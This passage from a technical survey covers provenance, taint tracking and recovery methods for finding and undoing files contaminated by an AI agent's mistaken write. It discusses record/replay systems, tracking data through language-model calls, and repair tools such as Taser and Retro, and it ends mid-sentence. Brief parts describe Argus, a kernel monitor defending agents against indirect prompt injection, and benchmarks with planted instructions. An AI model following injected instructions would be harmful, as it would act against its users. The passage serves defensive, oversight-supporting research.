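*Rain* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2017) combines Arnold's low-overhead recording with a more careful choice of what to replay. Arnold can record one process and not another, which is a problem if nobody knows in advance which process will matter, so Rain starts recording every program when it loads.

A kernel module logs system calls and sends them to a second machine, which builds a coarse process-file graph of all the logged activity.

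The analysis starts from a trigger, such as a warning from an antivirus company, a broken security rule or a file that differs from its original. For an agent's mistake, the trigger would be the bad write.

Rain prunes the graph by following its edges forward or backward from the trigger, or between two chosen points, and discarding everything it doesn't reach. In a three-hour recording with 19,634 nodes, a forward search from one altered file left 1,822 nodes.

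**Apply the interference test.** An input can affect an output of the same process only if the process read the input before it finished writing the output. Let *r* be the time of the first read and *w* the time of the last write. Rain considers a pair only if

***r* < *w***

In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a text editor saved a report before it opened a contract. The report can't contain anything from the contract, so Rain doesn't replay the editor. A compression program had read two files before writing its archive, so Rain has to replay it to find out which of them the archive contains.

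This test applies the same ordering rule as a process-file graph with versions, so it saves work but removes no extra false dependencies. In the running example, the report process read all its inputs before writing, so the test rules nothing out and the process has to be replayed.

Rain replays the process without taint tracking until the first relevant read, then turns tracking on and stops at the last relevant write. If several input-output pairs in one process need checking, Rain gives each input its own tag and checks all the pairs in one pass.

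Rain moves to the next hop only from outputs that the tracker confirmed. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a budget script reads an altered spreadsheet and writes a budget and a production plan. A document editor later uses the budget in a seasonal report. Rain replays the script first and needs to replay the editor only if the budget carries the tag.

This prevents false dependencies from multiplying. In the earlier chain, each process writes three files, two of which really depend on its input. Checking every process that the coarse graph reaches in five steps would take 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 replays. Working hop by hop with an exact tracker takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31.

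Checking one hop at a time can still produce a false chain, as with the label printer that reads only the address from a wrongly priced invoice. To avoid this, Rain can save a tag for every byte of a shared file, but this is optional because it slows tracking.

#### How many dependencies were false

Ji and colleagues tested Rain on five staged attacks, four of them from a DARPA exercise, with ordinary activity going on in the background. For each attack they ran three searches. The table gives the share of reported dependencies that they counted as false, before and after replay:

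| Attack | Recorded time | Backward or forward from one point: backward | Forward | Between two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser add-on steals and alters files | 3 h 2 min | 67.0% → 0% | 55.6% → 0% | 69.1% → 0% |
| Program maps the local network | 2 h 38 min | 70.3% → 23.4% | 84.7% → 13.0% | 66.6% → 0% |
| Program takes screenshots | 1 h 13 min | 90.5% → 0% | 82.1% → 0% | 77.4% → 0% |
| Browser exploit uses the camera | 39 min | 32.0% → 0% | 29.8% → 0% | 44.2% → 0% |
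| Browser exploit uses the microphone | 30 min | 39.7% → 0% | 48.2% → 0% | 29.3% → 0% |

In the coarse graph, between 29.3% and 90.5% of the dependencies were false. After replay, 13 of the 15 searches had no false dependencies. Ji and colleagues found overtainting from control flow in the other two.

The rates of zero are weaker evidence than they look. To count the possible dependencies, Ji and colleagues assumed that each output depended on every earlier input. They don't describe any independent test of which of these dependencies were real, such as changing an input and running the program again. The tracker's own results seem to have served as the standard, except where a closer look revealed overtainting. If so, a rate of zero mostly reflects comparing the tracker's results with themselves.

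The running example shows how misleading that could be. The coarse graph flags three outputs from `prices.csv`. Suppose the replay confirms only the invoice, because the tracker misses the branch that prints the warning line:

| | Judged by the tracker | Judged by the counterfactual definition |
|---|---|---|
| False share, coarse graph | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
| False share, after replay | 0% | 0% |
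| Contaminated outputs missed after replay | none | 1 of 2 |

The replay would have removed one false dependency and one real one, and the published figure would count both as improvements.

Rain could plausibly make this mistake. Ji and colleagues write that Rain follows control flow through indirect branches, in which the program calculates the address it jumps to. An ordinary test such as `p > 100` jumps to a fixed address, so Rain may not follow it. The paper reports no rate of missed dependencies. If Rain missed this one, it also wouldn't replay the programs that read the summary. Someone repairing files could reduce this risk by treating an output as unconfirmed, rather than clean, if the coarse graph flags it but the tracker doesn't.

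#### What Rain costs

Ji and colleagues timed only the searches between two points:

| Attack | Process groups tracked | Total analysis time |
|---|---|---|
| Browser add-on | 34 of 720 | 3,080 s |
| Network mapping | 13 of 138 | 1,460 s |
| Screenshots | 5 of 99 | 380 s |
| Camera | 19 of 141 | 1,083 s |
| Microphone | 11 of 310 | 988 s |

Rain tracked 82 of the 1,408 process groups, or 5.8%. The longest analysis took about 51 minutes for a three-hour recording.

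A forward search from an agent's bad write would probably take longer. For the browser add-on, pruning left 1,822 nodes in the forward search, compared with 389 in the search between two points. The times assume the replays run in parallel, so they reflect the slowest replay rather than the total work.

Recording overhead averaged 3.22% on the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks, which mostly compute, and 5.35% on a set of multithreaded benchmarks on four cores. It reached 50% on work that mostly involves files and networks, such as downloading a video or compiling a large library. The higher overhead matters for coding agents, which spend much of their time building software and installing packages.

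Rain needed 2.5 to 4 GB of storage a day on a desktop. Compiling a library of about 235 MB produced 740 MB of logs, because it also had to save the temporary files that the compiler read back.

### RTAG: following data between machines

Rain treats other computers as black boxes, but an agent's bad file may spread to them. If the agent pushes the file to a code server, a colleague's computer can download it minutes later.

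Replaying both machines creates a timing problem. Suppose a client and a server exchange messages over an encrypted connection. A tracker replaying the server needs the tags on the client's first message, but the client's next message may depend on the server's reply, so the two replays would keep stopping to wait for each other.

*Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents RTAG, a system built on Rain that lets each replay use temporary tags. The server's replay can record that byte 40 of its output came from byte 12 of the incoming message while the origin of byte 12 is still unknown. RTAG joins the results once both replays have finished.

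To join them, RTAG needs a permanent name for every byte on every machine. The 208-bit name combines the machine's hardware address, three details that identify the file, and the byte's position. RTAG adds a version number for files that programs overwrite. If a program writes a password to `results`, sends it, and then writes a private key to the same place, the version number distinguishes the password from the key.

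Carrying 208-bit tags through every instruction would use a lot of memory. The temporary tags are much smaller because the recording already shows how many bytes the process read. For example, four bits are enough to distinguish ten input bytes. No replay in the tests needed more than three bytes per tag.

For connections that deliver bytes in order, RTAG matches sent and received bytes by position, which adds nothing to the traffic. For connections that can lose messages, it adds a four-byte number to each message.

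Ji and colleagues tested RTAG on five staged attacks and on a file that spread through a network of 12 computers. Running the replays in parallel took 60% to 90% less time than running them in sequence, and memory use fell by up to 90%. Recording added 4.84% to the running time of the SPEC benchmarks and up to 50% to that of file and network work. The recordings used 2.5 to 4 GB of storage a day for a desktop and about 1.5 GB for a small code server.

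All 15 searches matched what Ji and colleagues call the ground truth. They don't explain how they established it, although they had staged the attacks and would have known the main route the data took. Most of the attacks copied data, such as a private key, database records or an audio file. Byte-level tracking handles copies well, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle cases like the warning line.

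### What replay can't cover

Rain's tests ran on 32-bit Ubuntu 12.04, a Linux release from 2012. RTAG also supports the 64-bit version. Both systems depend on changes to the kernel and to a standard library, so using either on a current machine would require substantial porting. Neither can replay what happens inside the kernel.

A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing controls which goes first. Arnold records the order in which threads coordinate but not each memory access, so a race can turn out differently on replay. When a replay goes wrong, Arnold can find the race and add code that records its outcome in future runs, but this doesn't repair the recording the investigator already has. Devecsery and colleagues found few such races in practice, and suspect that trying the possible orders would usually reveal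 the right one.

A graphics processor can write results straight into a program's memory without a system call that a recorder could log. Pin also can't observe the instructions that the graphics processor executes. Even if a recorder saved the results as outside input, they wouldn't carry the tags from the original data.

**Storage and privacy.** At 4 GB a day, a year of recordings takes about 1.5 TB per machine. The recordings can also reproduce passwords, private messages and anything else that was ever in memory. Devecsery and colleagues suggest letting users remove sensitive parts, but nobody can trace data through the removed parts.

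Replay requires a recording of the program reading the bad file. The program may have run on a contractor's laptop or in a cloud service where nobody was recording, or the company may have deleted the recording before anyone noticed the mistake. The investigator then has to rely on whatever ordinary logs exist.

### Recorders available now

Programmers use record and replay today, mainly to find bugs that appear only occasionally. Mozilla created the best-known free tool, rr, to catch such failures in Firefox. It needs neither a modified kernel nor a virtual machine. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) reports slowdowns below 2× on important workloads, so rr slows many tasks considerably more than Arnold or Rain does.

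Version 5.9.0 of rr came out in February 2025. According to NewReleases' *github rr-debugger/rr 5.9.0*, it works with the default security setting of most Linux distributions on kernel 6.10 or later. Developers were still fixing bugs in rr in March 2026.

Undo sells a commercial recorder and has scheduled patches for release 9.2 until the end of August 2026. The recorder translates a program's instructions as they run and saves everything that could make a second run differ. Undo and rr are debugging tools, so an investigator would still have to add a taint tracker and a way to connect the recordings of different programs.

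Speed would also remain a problem. Quinn, Devecsery and colleagues found that complex tracking queries can take up to 100 times as long as the original run. Their system, JetStream, cuts a recording into consecutive slices and tracks them at the same time on a cluster of computers.

### Replaying an agent without calling its model

Exact replay of an agent's process doesn't require running the language model again. If the model runs on a company's servers, its reply reaches the agent as bytes from a network connection, and the recorder saves them like any other input. The reply arrives encrypted, but replay also supplies the random numbers the program used to make its keys, so the program decrypts the reply into the same text.

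The same is true of a model running in another process on the same machine, as long as the recorder keeps the reply. To save space, Arnold can discard data that passes between processes and regenerate it later by replaying the process that produced it. Regenerating a local model's reply would mean running the model again, probably on a graphics processor that Arnold can't replay.

Several recent tools record agents at a higher level. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. In the paper's tests, full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. These tests used simulated models, so they show that the replay mechanism works but not how well it would work with a real provider.

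*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that saves each reply under a hash of the complete request. When the agent makes the same request during replay, the system returns the saved reply. *PACE* (2026) also reuses saved replies, and has a separate mode that calls the model again, so the results can vary.

Such records are much smaller than a recording of a whole process, but they can't support byte-level tracking. Chronicle saves a tool's inputs and outputs, but not the computation between them. If the agent called the report program as a tool, Chronicle's record could show that the call happened but not which prices reached which PDF. An investigator would also need a process-level recording of the report program.

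#### Changing the price

An exact replay shows how data moved when the price was 120, but not what would have happened with a price of 90, which the counterfactual definition requires us to know. Once the price changes, the program may make different system calls, and the recording has no results for them. PANDA can't continue from such a change at all, because it doesn't save the state of the emulated disks and network cards.

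A recording still makes the comparison easier because it preserves the original input files and the times the program received. An investigator can therefore rerun the report program in an isolated folder with only the price changed. That test doesn't need a model either, since the report program doesn't use one.

Replay needs the model when the change reaches the agent. Suppose the agent read `summary.txt` and then decided whether to email the sales team. With the price restored, the summary has no warning line, so the agent's next request changes and the saved reply no longer fits it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks different questions.

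Chronicle lets the developer choose which steps run again. In its tests, the model's first reply came from the record, the corrected tool ran, and the model's second step ran again to respond to the new result. With a real model, that second reply could differ for reasons unrelated to the correction. *Replayable Financial Agents* notes that even fixing the seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, doesn't guarantee the same answer.

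## When contaminated text passes through a language model

Until now, every program that read `prices.csv` was ordinary software. Suppose a second agent reads it next. A shop manager asks this agent for a memo on the spring promotion, which should exclude anything over £100, and then for a note of who is working on Friday. The agent runs `cat prices.csv`, finds the desk lamp listed at 120, and writes `memo.txt`, which tells staff to leave the lamp out of the promotion. It then reads `staff.csv` and writes `cover.txt`, which says that Priya is working on Friday.

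The cover note is clean, but the memo is contaminated even though the number 120 doesn't appear in it. The lamp really costs 90, so the memo would have included the lamp if the first agent hadn't made its mistake.

### Following the bytes to the model and back

A byte-level tracker that covers the second agent and its commands would see this:

1. `cat` reads the file, and the three digits of the wrong price get the tag P.
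2. `cat` sends the list through a pipe to the agent's process, and the tags go with it.
3. The agent copies the list into a request, along with the manager's instructions. The three digits still have their tags.
4. The agent encrypts the request and sends it to the company that runs the model.
5. A reply arrives from the network as new bytes.
6. The agent decrypts the reply and writes its text to `memo.txt`.

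The tags are exact up to step 3, but no rule connects the bytes that leave in step 4 with the bytes that arrive in step 5. The tracker can treat the reply as new data with no tags, or it can give every byte of the reply every tag in the request. Agents usually resend the conversation with each request, so the price list is also in the request that produces the cover note:

| Rule for the reply | `memo.txt` (contaminated) | `cover.txt` (clean) |
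|---|---|---|
| no tags | missed | correctly left out |
| every tag in the request | correctly flagged | falsely flagged |

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used tools for tracing data through source code, lose the flow at this point. Searching the reply for copied text would not reliably recover the flow, because in the real prompts the team studied, some inputs came back word for word but others as a paraphrase, a summary or a single score. The memo is an extreme case, since the only trace of the price left in it is a decision.

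Finer tags on the agent's machine can't fix this. Even if every digit had its own file-and-offset pair, the tracker could locate the price exactly in the request but still couldn't identify which words of the reply the price affected.

The agent could send its tags along with the request, as Taint-Exchange does between processes, but the company would have to run its model under a tracker too. Even that would probably leave the same choice. A model calculates a score for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) by combining numbers from all the text so far. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Sightline* that attention, which moves information between positions in the text, uses every input at least a little. The ordinary rule for arithmetic would therefore give each score the tags of nearly the whole request. The program then compares the scores and looks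 up the winning word in a table. A tracker that follows only data loses all the tags at that step, while one that also follows branches and lookups keeps them all.

For a single call, tagging the whole reply produces fewer false positives than one might expect. Xu and colleagues took prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects and found that only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the reply, so tagging everything would have been wrong only for those. But those prompts had fewer than two inputs each on average, while an agent's request can contain dozens of files from earlier in the session, most of them irrelevant to the next reply.

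### One tag for the whole session

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe Argus, which monitors an agent from inside the Linux kernel and tries to keep sensitive data from going to the wrong place. Argus doesn't have to work out what the model did with the data, because it tags the agent's whole process:

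- A process becomes tainted when it opens a sensitive or tainted file for reading.
- A file becomes tainted when a tainted process opens it for writing.
- Taint also passes through pipes and local sockets whenever a process reads or writes them.
- A child process starts with its parent's taint.
- Taint lasts until the session ends.

These rules are coarse, like Agent-Warden's, but Argus follows pipes directly. Because it acts when a process opens a file, it covers memory-mapped files too, but it also taints a process that opens a file and reads nothing.

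If `prices.csv` counts as sensitive, `cat` becomes tainted when it opens the file and passes the taint to the agent through the pipe. The agent is tainted before it contacts the model and stays tainted whatever the model sends back, so Argus correctly taints the memo without examining its contents.

It also taints the cover note and every file the agent's later commands write, just as a process-file graph flags everything a long-running server writes after one bad request.

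Argus starts taint only at files on a list, which covers passwords, keys and any paths its operators add. Somebody would have had to add `prices.csv` before the second agent ran, when nobody knew that it contained a mistake. Adding every business file in advance would solve that problem but would soon taint almost every session. Argus also tracks only one agent's process tree, so if a colleague's program read the memo the next day, Argus would not follow the contamination into that program.

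The paper gives some evidence of how Argus treats ordinary work. Kashyap and colleagues ran 43 harmless tasks with each of four models and counted the runs in which Argus raised an alert:

| Model running the agent | Harmless runs with an alert |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.9% |

These percentages are weak evidence of how often the taint was wrong. A falsely tainted file that stays on the disk triggers no alert. Taint matters to Argus mainly when a process tries to send data over the network, because Argus then checks even destinations it would normally allow. Most of the files in a session could therefore have wrong taint even if the alert rate were zero. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the false alerts mainly to web addresses the agent worked out during the task, and to harmless commands that listed running processes.

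### Labels on individual memories

Many agents save facts from one session for use in later ones. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each saved fact its own two-part label, which records whether the source is trusted and whether it is secret. When a system combines labels, it keeps the worse value of each part.

Their example is a session that contains three things:

| Content | Trust | Secrecy |
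|---|---|---|
| a user's preference | trusted | public |
| a private email | trusted | secret |
| an excerpt from a web page | untrusted | public |
| **one label for the whole session** | **untrusted** | **secret** |

The combined label fits none of the three. Zou and colleagues consider session labels safe, because they never miss an influence, but unusable, because one web page can make everything the agent remembers off limits. AgentKernel instead does the following:

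1. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. It picks out facts that might be worth remembering.
3. For each fact, it determines which segments support it.
4. It looks for the least restrictive label that still supports the fact, allowing a small, adjustable loss.
5. If several such labels are equally good, it keeps them all rather than merging them.

The same method could label memories by file. After the second agent's session, the memory "the lamp is not in the promotion" should have the label for `prices.csv`, and "Priya works on Fridays" should have only the label for `staff.csv`. A later agent could then use the second memory without inheriting the wrong price.

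That depends on getting steps 1 and 3 right. Zou and colleagues concede that if the system divides the conversation wrongly, a memory's label can omit one of its real sources. A session label can't omit a source this way. Zou and colleagues are mainly concerned about text that someone has written to blur the boundaries, but even an ordinary sentence such as "Priya will promote everything except the lamp on Friday" mixes two sources.

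Step 3 can also miss contaminated files because it looks for segments that support a memory, and Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence. A tool's output can change what an agent decides without being evidence for anything the agent later writes. If the high price led the agent to drop a planned lamp display and save a new shop layout, the price list influenced the layout but isn't evidence for it.

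We don't know how often AgentKernel would make these mistakes, because Zou and colleagues present a design and a security argument without an experiment. Their comparison with six other systems rests on their own ratings of each system's features. They point out that separate limits on what each tool may do would still apply if a label were wrong. Those limits could stop a harmful action, but they would not stop the agent from writing a memo it was allowed to write, or help anyone find that memo later.

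### Searching the agent's log for rewrites and decisions

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the agent finishes its work. The log must include the prompts, the model's intermediate reasoning, each tool call with its result, and each use of memory. The user chooses which tools count as sources, such as reading an email, and which count as sinks, such as sending one.

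NeuroTaint builds a graph with one node for each tool call. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's labels too, and restores them when a later session retrieves the text. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an agent stores a revenue forecast and uses it in a report days later. A tracker that discarded its labels at the end of the first session could not connect the report to that session.

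At each sink, NeuroTaint runs up to five tests on the sources that could have reached it:

1. **Marker:** NeuroTaint adds a random code to the source text when the agent first reads it, then looks for the code in the output.
2. **Wording:** It measures the longest sequence of text that the source and the output share, and counts a match if this is at least 15% of the shorter text.
3. **Meaning:** It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. A score of 0.60 or more counts as a match, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
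4. **Passages:** It compares the output with small pieces of the source, because one relevant sentence can get lost in a long page.
5. **Decision:** If the other tests find nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same tool call if the source had contained only neutral text.

The memo shares few words with a table of prices, so NeuroTaint's result would probably depend on the last test, which checks for control dependence. Control dependence is harder to trace here than in ordinary code because the model has no visible branch for a tracker to inspect.

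#### How accurate it was

Cai and colleagues built a test set called TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that controls how information flows through an agent:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences found | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
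| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES is a weak baseline for this task. A tool that flagged all 400 scenarios would have had a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67, well above FIDES's. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it didn't work properly with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover control flow that depends on data, so some scenarios test for something outside that guarantee.

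NeuroTaint's own results varied with the kind of evidence that a scenario required:

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint's recall |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 15 | 100% |
| shared wording | 45 | 100% |
| similar meaning | 85 | 88.2% |
| matching passage | 15 | 100% |
| influence on a decision | 40 | 92.5% |

In ten of the 13 misses, the output was similar in meaning to the source, and in most of these the agent had paraphrased the text several times. In the other three, the source changed what the agent did but left little trace in the output. Most false alarms were for outputs on the same topic as the source or outputs the model could have written from general knowledge.

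The two systems perform about the same on two older test sets. Both had F1 scores above 0.99 on InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. But those sets test whether an agent did something unsafe, not whether a particular source influenced it.

The TaintBench labels record what each scenario was meant to produce, and nobody reran the agent without the source to check whether the source had influenced it. The labels can therefore be wrong when an agent doesn't act as planned. When Cai and colleagues replaced the small model running the agent with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model often declined to take the planned action. If so, many of the apparent misses were cases where the source had no influence.

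The scenarios also tend to involve distinctive text, such as a planted instruction or a confidential medical note. The 92.5% recall for decisions may not hold for a much smaller change, such as a wrong digit in a table.

### Reading the model's attention

Xu and colleagues' system, Sightline, runs the recorded prompt and reply through the language model again and measures the model's internal attention from each part of the reply to each input. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, then estimates which inputs the reply used.

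Xu and colleagues proved that small changes to an input can affect a standard model's reply only through attention, but that very low attention doesn't rule out an influence. In one of their constructed cases, an input gets about two billionths of the attention, yet changing it reverses the output. An input can also get a lot of attention and have no effect. Sightline therefore can't certify that a particular input had no influence, but its user can choose roughly how often it may miss an influence.

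In tests on four models with the limit set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false ones that tagging everything would have produced. In a separate test on 120 steps of an agent's work, with the limit set at 5%, it missed 3.9% of the real labels and removed half of the unnecessary ones.

Most of these figures depend on other language models' judgements. Three models read each prompt and reply and voted on whether the reply reflected the input. A stronger check used 476 replies that contained a unique name, number or other value that Xu and colleagues had planted in the prompt. Sightline connected all of them to the right input but, unlike the memo, these replies all contained exact copies.

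Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its attention weights. Xu and colleagues found that a different, openly available model could read the recorded text instead and do about as well. An investigator would therefore need only the second agent's saved requests and replies.

A 1% miss rate is low for one call, but an agent may pass information through many calls. If a fact passes through 20 calls in a row, each with an independent 1% chance of losing it, the chance that at least one call loses it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

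### Judgements and recorded copies

When DataTracker links a byte of an invoice to a byte of a price list, the link records a copy or calculation that the program carried out. Anyone with a recording of the run can replay it and check the link. NeuroTaint and Sightline instead report how likely an influence seems. NeuroTaint's decision test includes a confidence score, but this is only the number that the judging model gave its own answer.

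The decision test also detects whether the memo depended on the source as a whole, while repair requires knowing whether the error in the source changed the memo. The test replaces the whole source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found." The agent couldn't have written the memo without a price list, so the test should link the memo to `prices.csv`. It would also link them if the first agent had wrongly entered 95, even though that error would have left the lamp in the promotion and the memo unchanged. A comparison of meaning has a similar limitation, because a memo about lamp prices resembles the price list whether the lamp costs 90 or 120.

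For a closer test, the investigator could put the 90 back into the saved request and ask the model again. Because replies can vary, the investigator could send each version 20 times and compare how often the memo leaves out the lamp. If the memo left it out 19 times with the wrong price and once with the right one, the price almost certainly made the difference.

The investigator would have to correct every copy of the price in the request, because correcting only one may change nothing. An agent's conversation may contain the original list, a summary of it and the model's own earlier comments. Xu and colleagues tested a method that removes one input at a time and checks whether the model's reply becomes less likely. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the method scored at least 92.9 when the prompt contained one copy of the relevant text, and between 54.0 and 68.8 when it contained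 two extra copies.

Repeating every request this way would be slow, so coarse labels can help choose which ones to check. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a similar combination to protect private data. Cautious taint tracking first selects every record that might have influenced an outgoing message. A separate model call then checks the message against those records for copies, paraphrases and coded references. For the second agent, the coarse step would select both the memo and the cover note, and the closer check could clear the cover note. If the check found no link to the memo either, a person should still read the memo.

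## Which granularity is needed to undo an agent's writes

An investigator needs only as much detail as the repair will use. Restoring an old copy of a file takes less information than correcting one line of it, and rerunning a program takes a different kind of information.

| Remedy | What the investigator must know | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a whole file | whether that file is contaminated | a correct yes or no, and an older copy |
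| Undo a bad edit but keep later good ones | which part of the file is wrong | byte ranges, or a history of each record |
| Re-run the programs that read bad input | which runs read it, and in what order | a process-file graph |
| Declare a file clean | that no influence reached it | any method that misses nothing |

Coding agents already restore whole files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, which saves a file's contents before each change and can restore them with one command. Byte-level tags would add nothing to this kind of whole-file restore. The quick version of OpenDev's log covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so it would miss a shell command that rewrote a file. OpenDev also takes a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files.

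If someone notices the agent's wrong price at once, restoring the old `prices.csv` is enough. But if a colleague has since added a product, restoring the old copy deletes it. To keep the product, we need to know that the agent changed only three digits in one row. A history of each row is more robust than byte positions, which shift whenever someone inserts a line above.

Edits are harder to undo separately when they affect the same part of a system. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether a system could undo one change to an agent's own setup while keeping a valid later change. It succeeded in 81.0% of 300 cases when the two changes affected different parts of the setup, but in only 43.7% when they affected the same part.

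Re-running programs requires a list of runs. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a query that returns every agent run downstream of a faulty input. The query skips links that show only that one agent delegated a task to another, because the task may have had nothing to do with the input. The list can include some unaffected runs, since re-running them wastes computer time but produces the same output and loses no one's work.

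Declaring a file clean is the most demanding use. Salas (2026), in *Change-Provenant Supervision*, notes that a dependency graph can't show that it is complete, because a complete graph and one with a missing link can look identical. Salas tested this on synthetic training examples, some of which became invalid when a policy changed. Across six policy changes, the graph flagged 56 examples, including all 40 invalid ones. With one important link removed for each change, it found only 34 of the invalid examples. A separate check of every example the graph hadn't flagged exposed the problem all six times.

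Neither a process-file graph with gaps in its recording nor data-only byte tracking can therefore clear a file.

### Taser: reverting whatever the taint reached

Taser, Goel and colleagues' recovery system, treats a file's name, contents and attributes (such as permissions) as separate objects. Under its most cautious rules, taint spreads whenever a process starts or communicates with another process, or reads or writes any of these objects. It also spreads through network connections.

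These rules tainted far too much, so Taser has more lenient policies that ignore some of them:

- NoI ignores signals and other direct communication between processes.
- NoIAN also ignores reading a file's name or attributes.
- NoIANC also ignores reading a file's contents. Taint still spreads when a tainted process starts another process or writes something, and when a process runs a tainted program or reads from a tainted connection.

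Taser reduces false dependencies in two other ways. It can end a server process's taint when the process switches to a different network connection, an early form of execution unit. An administrator can also list files, such as login records, that never pass taint on.

To repair a tainted file, Taser restores it from an old snapshot and replays the legitimate writes up to the first tainted one. If a lenient policy has allowed legitimate writes after that point, a person has to merge them by hand.

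Goel and colleagues staged six incidents, four of them break-ins and two of them mainly administrators' mistakes. A correct repair of all six took 1,805 actions, such as removing a file or restoring its permissions. These are the errors summed over the six incidents:

| Policy | Wrongly reverted, after a day | Missed, after a day | Wrongly reverted, after a week | Missed, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
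| restore a full snapshot | 7,338 | 0 | 26,654 | 0 |
| NoI | 16 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| NoIAN | 11 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| NoIANC | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Even the worst of Taser's policies kept nearly all the good work that a snapshot would have discarded. But these results depend on lists of ignored files that Goel and colleagues adjusted after seeing the first results. In one incident, the attacker had edited the password file, which every later login read, so Taser tainted all those logins. Adding the password file to the list fixed that, but it also made the NoIAN policy miss two pictures that the attacker downloaded in a later session.

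No policy was best in every case, so Goel and colleagues recommend running several and comparing the results. The policies are probably right about the actions they all agree on, and a person checks the rest. After a day, NoI and NoIANC disagreed on only 19 actions across all six incidents.

That approach would work badly for the wrong price because the two policies would give opposite results for all three reports. The report process isn't the agent's child, and its only connection to the agent is that it read `prices.csv`. NoIANC ignores such reads, so it would flag none of the reports, while NoI would flag all of them.

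Taser had low overhead. Logging slowed a build of the Linux kernel by 0.6% and cut a busy web server's output by 7.4%. Tracing a week of activity took about an hour, and the repair took about a minute.

### Retro: running the affected steps again

Taser decides what to revert from the dependencies alone. Retro, the system that Kim and colleagues built five years later, checks whether each dependency made a difference. It keeps snapshots of the file system and a log of every action with its inputs and results. A repair works like this:

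1. Retro replaces the bad action with a harmless one, such as a write of zero bytes.
2. It rolls back the files that the action changed.
3. It goes through later actions that used those files, in their original order. If an action's inputs are the same as before, Retro skips it.
4. If the inputs differ, Retro runs the action again, then repeats the process for anything that used its results.

Retro can also re-run part of a program. In Kim and colleagues' main example, an attacker, Eve, adds an account to the password file, and a user, Alice, later logs in. The login program reads that file, so Taser's cautious rules would taint Alice's whole session. Retro re-runs only the function that looks up Alice's entry. The entry is the same without Eve's change, so Retro leaves the session alone.

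The number of processes, functions and files that Retro had to repair shows how much this check helps:

| Attack | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| attacker changes a password | 7 | 724 |
| attacker deletes log entries | 99 | 100 |
| Eve's attack | 190 | 874 |
| attacker replaces the login server | 880 | 880 |

The check made no difference in the last case because every later login really had used the attacker's program.

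Kim and colleagues tested ten attacks, including Taser's six incidents, and report that Retro repaired them all with no false positives or negatives. Six repairs needed no human help. Two required someone to confirm that a session belonged to the attacker, and the other two required someone to redo affected work by hand.

In one of the shared incidents, an attacker deleted records from a database that other people were still updating. Taser restored the whole database files to their state before the deletion, which lost the legitimate updates made afterwards. Goel and colleagues recorded no false positives for this repair, but Kim and colleagues recorded one under the same policy, presumably because of the lost updates. In Kim and colleagues' version of the incident, Retro preserved the later updates by restoring the database and then re-running the script that had made them.

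Retro needs a much more detailed log than Taser. It slowed a conference's paper-submission site by 35% and a heavily loaded web server by 127%, and it stored between 4 and 150 GB a day. A spare processor core removed almost all of the submission site's slowdown. Repairing a one-line change to a log file took 0.3 seconds with a small log and 4.7 seconds with one 10,000 times larger, so repair time depends mostly on how far the damage spread.

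*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents with long-term memory. The system traces what a faulty memory reached, keeps anything with independent support, and re-runs only the steps needed to correct the agent's last answer. It corrected 85.3% of answers in 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which used a language model to judge what to repair. It also made 41.8% fewer model calls.

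But the original error came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used its repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. This may be partly because the test for independent support is lenient. A travel plan that specifies a destination and a budget is kept if one sound source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory.

### Airlock: stopping the spread while agents are working

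Taser and Retro repair damage after it has happened. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that tries to contain a bad output while other agents are still using it.

Airlock gives every version of a file or message its own identity, calculated from its contents, and records which tasks received it. When an alert names a faulty version, Airlock traces forward in time order. A task or version *v* becomes tainted if it used something tainted, *u*, no earlier than *u* itself became tainted:

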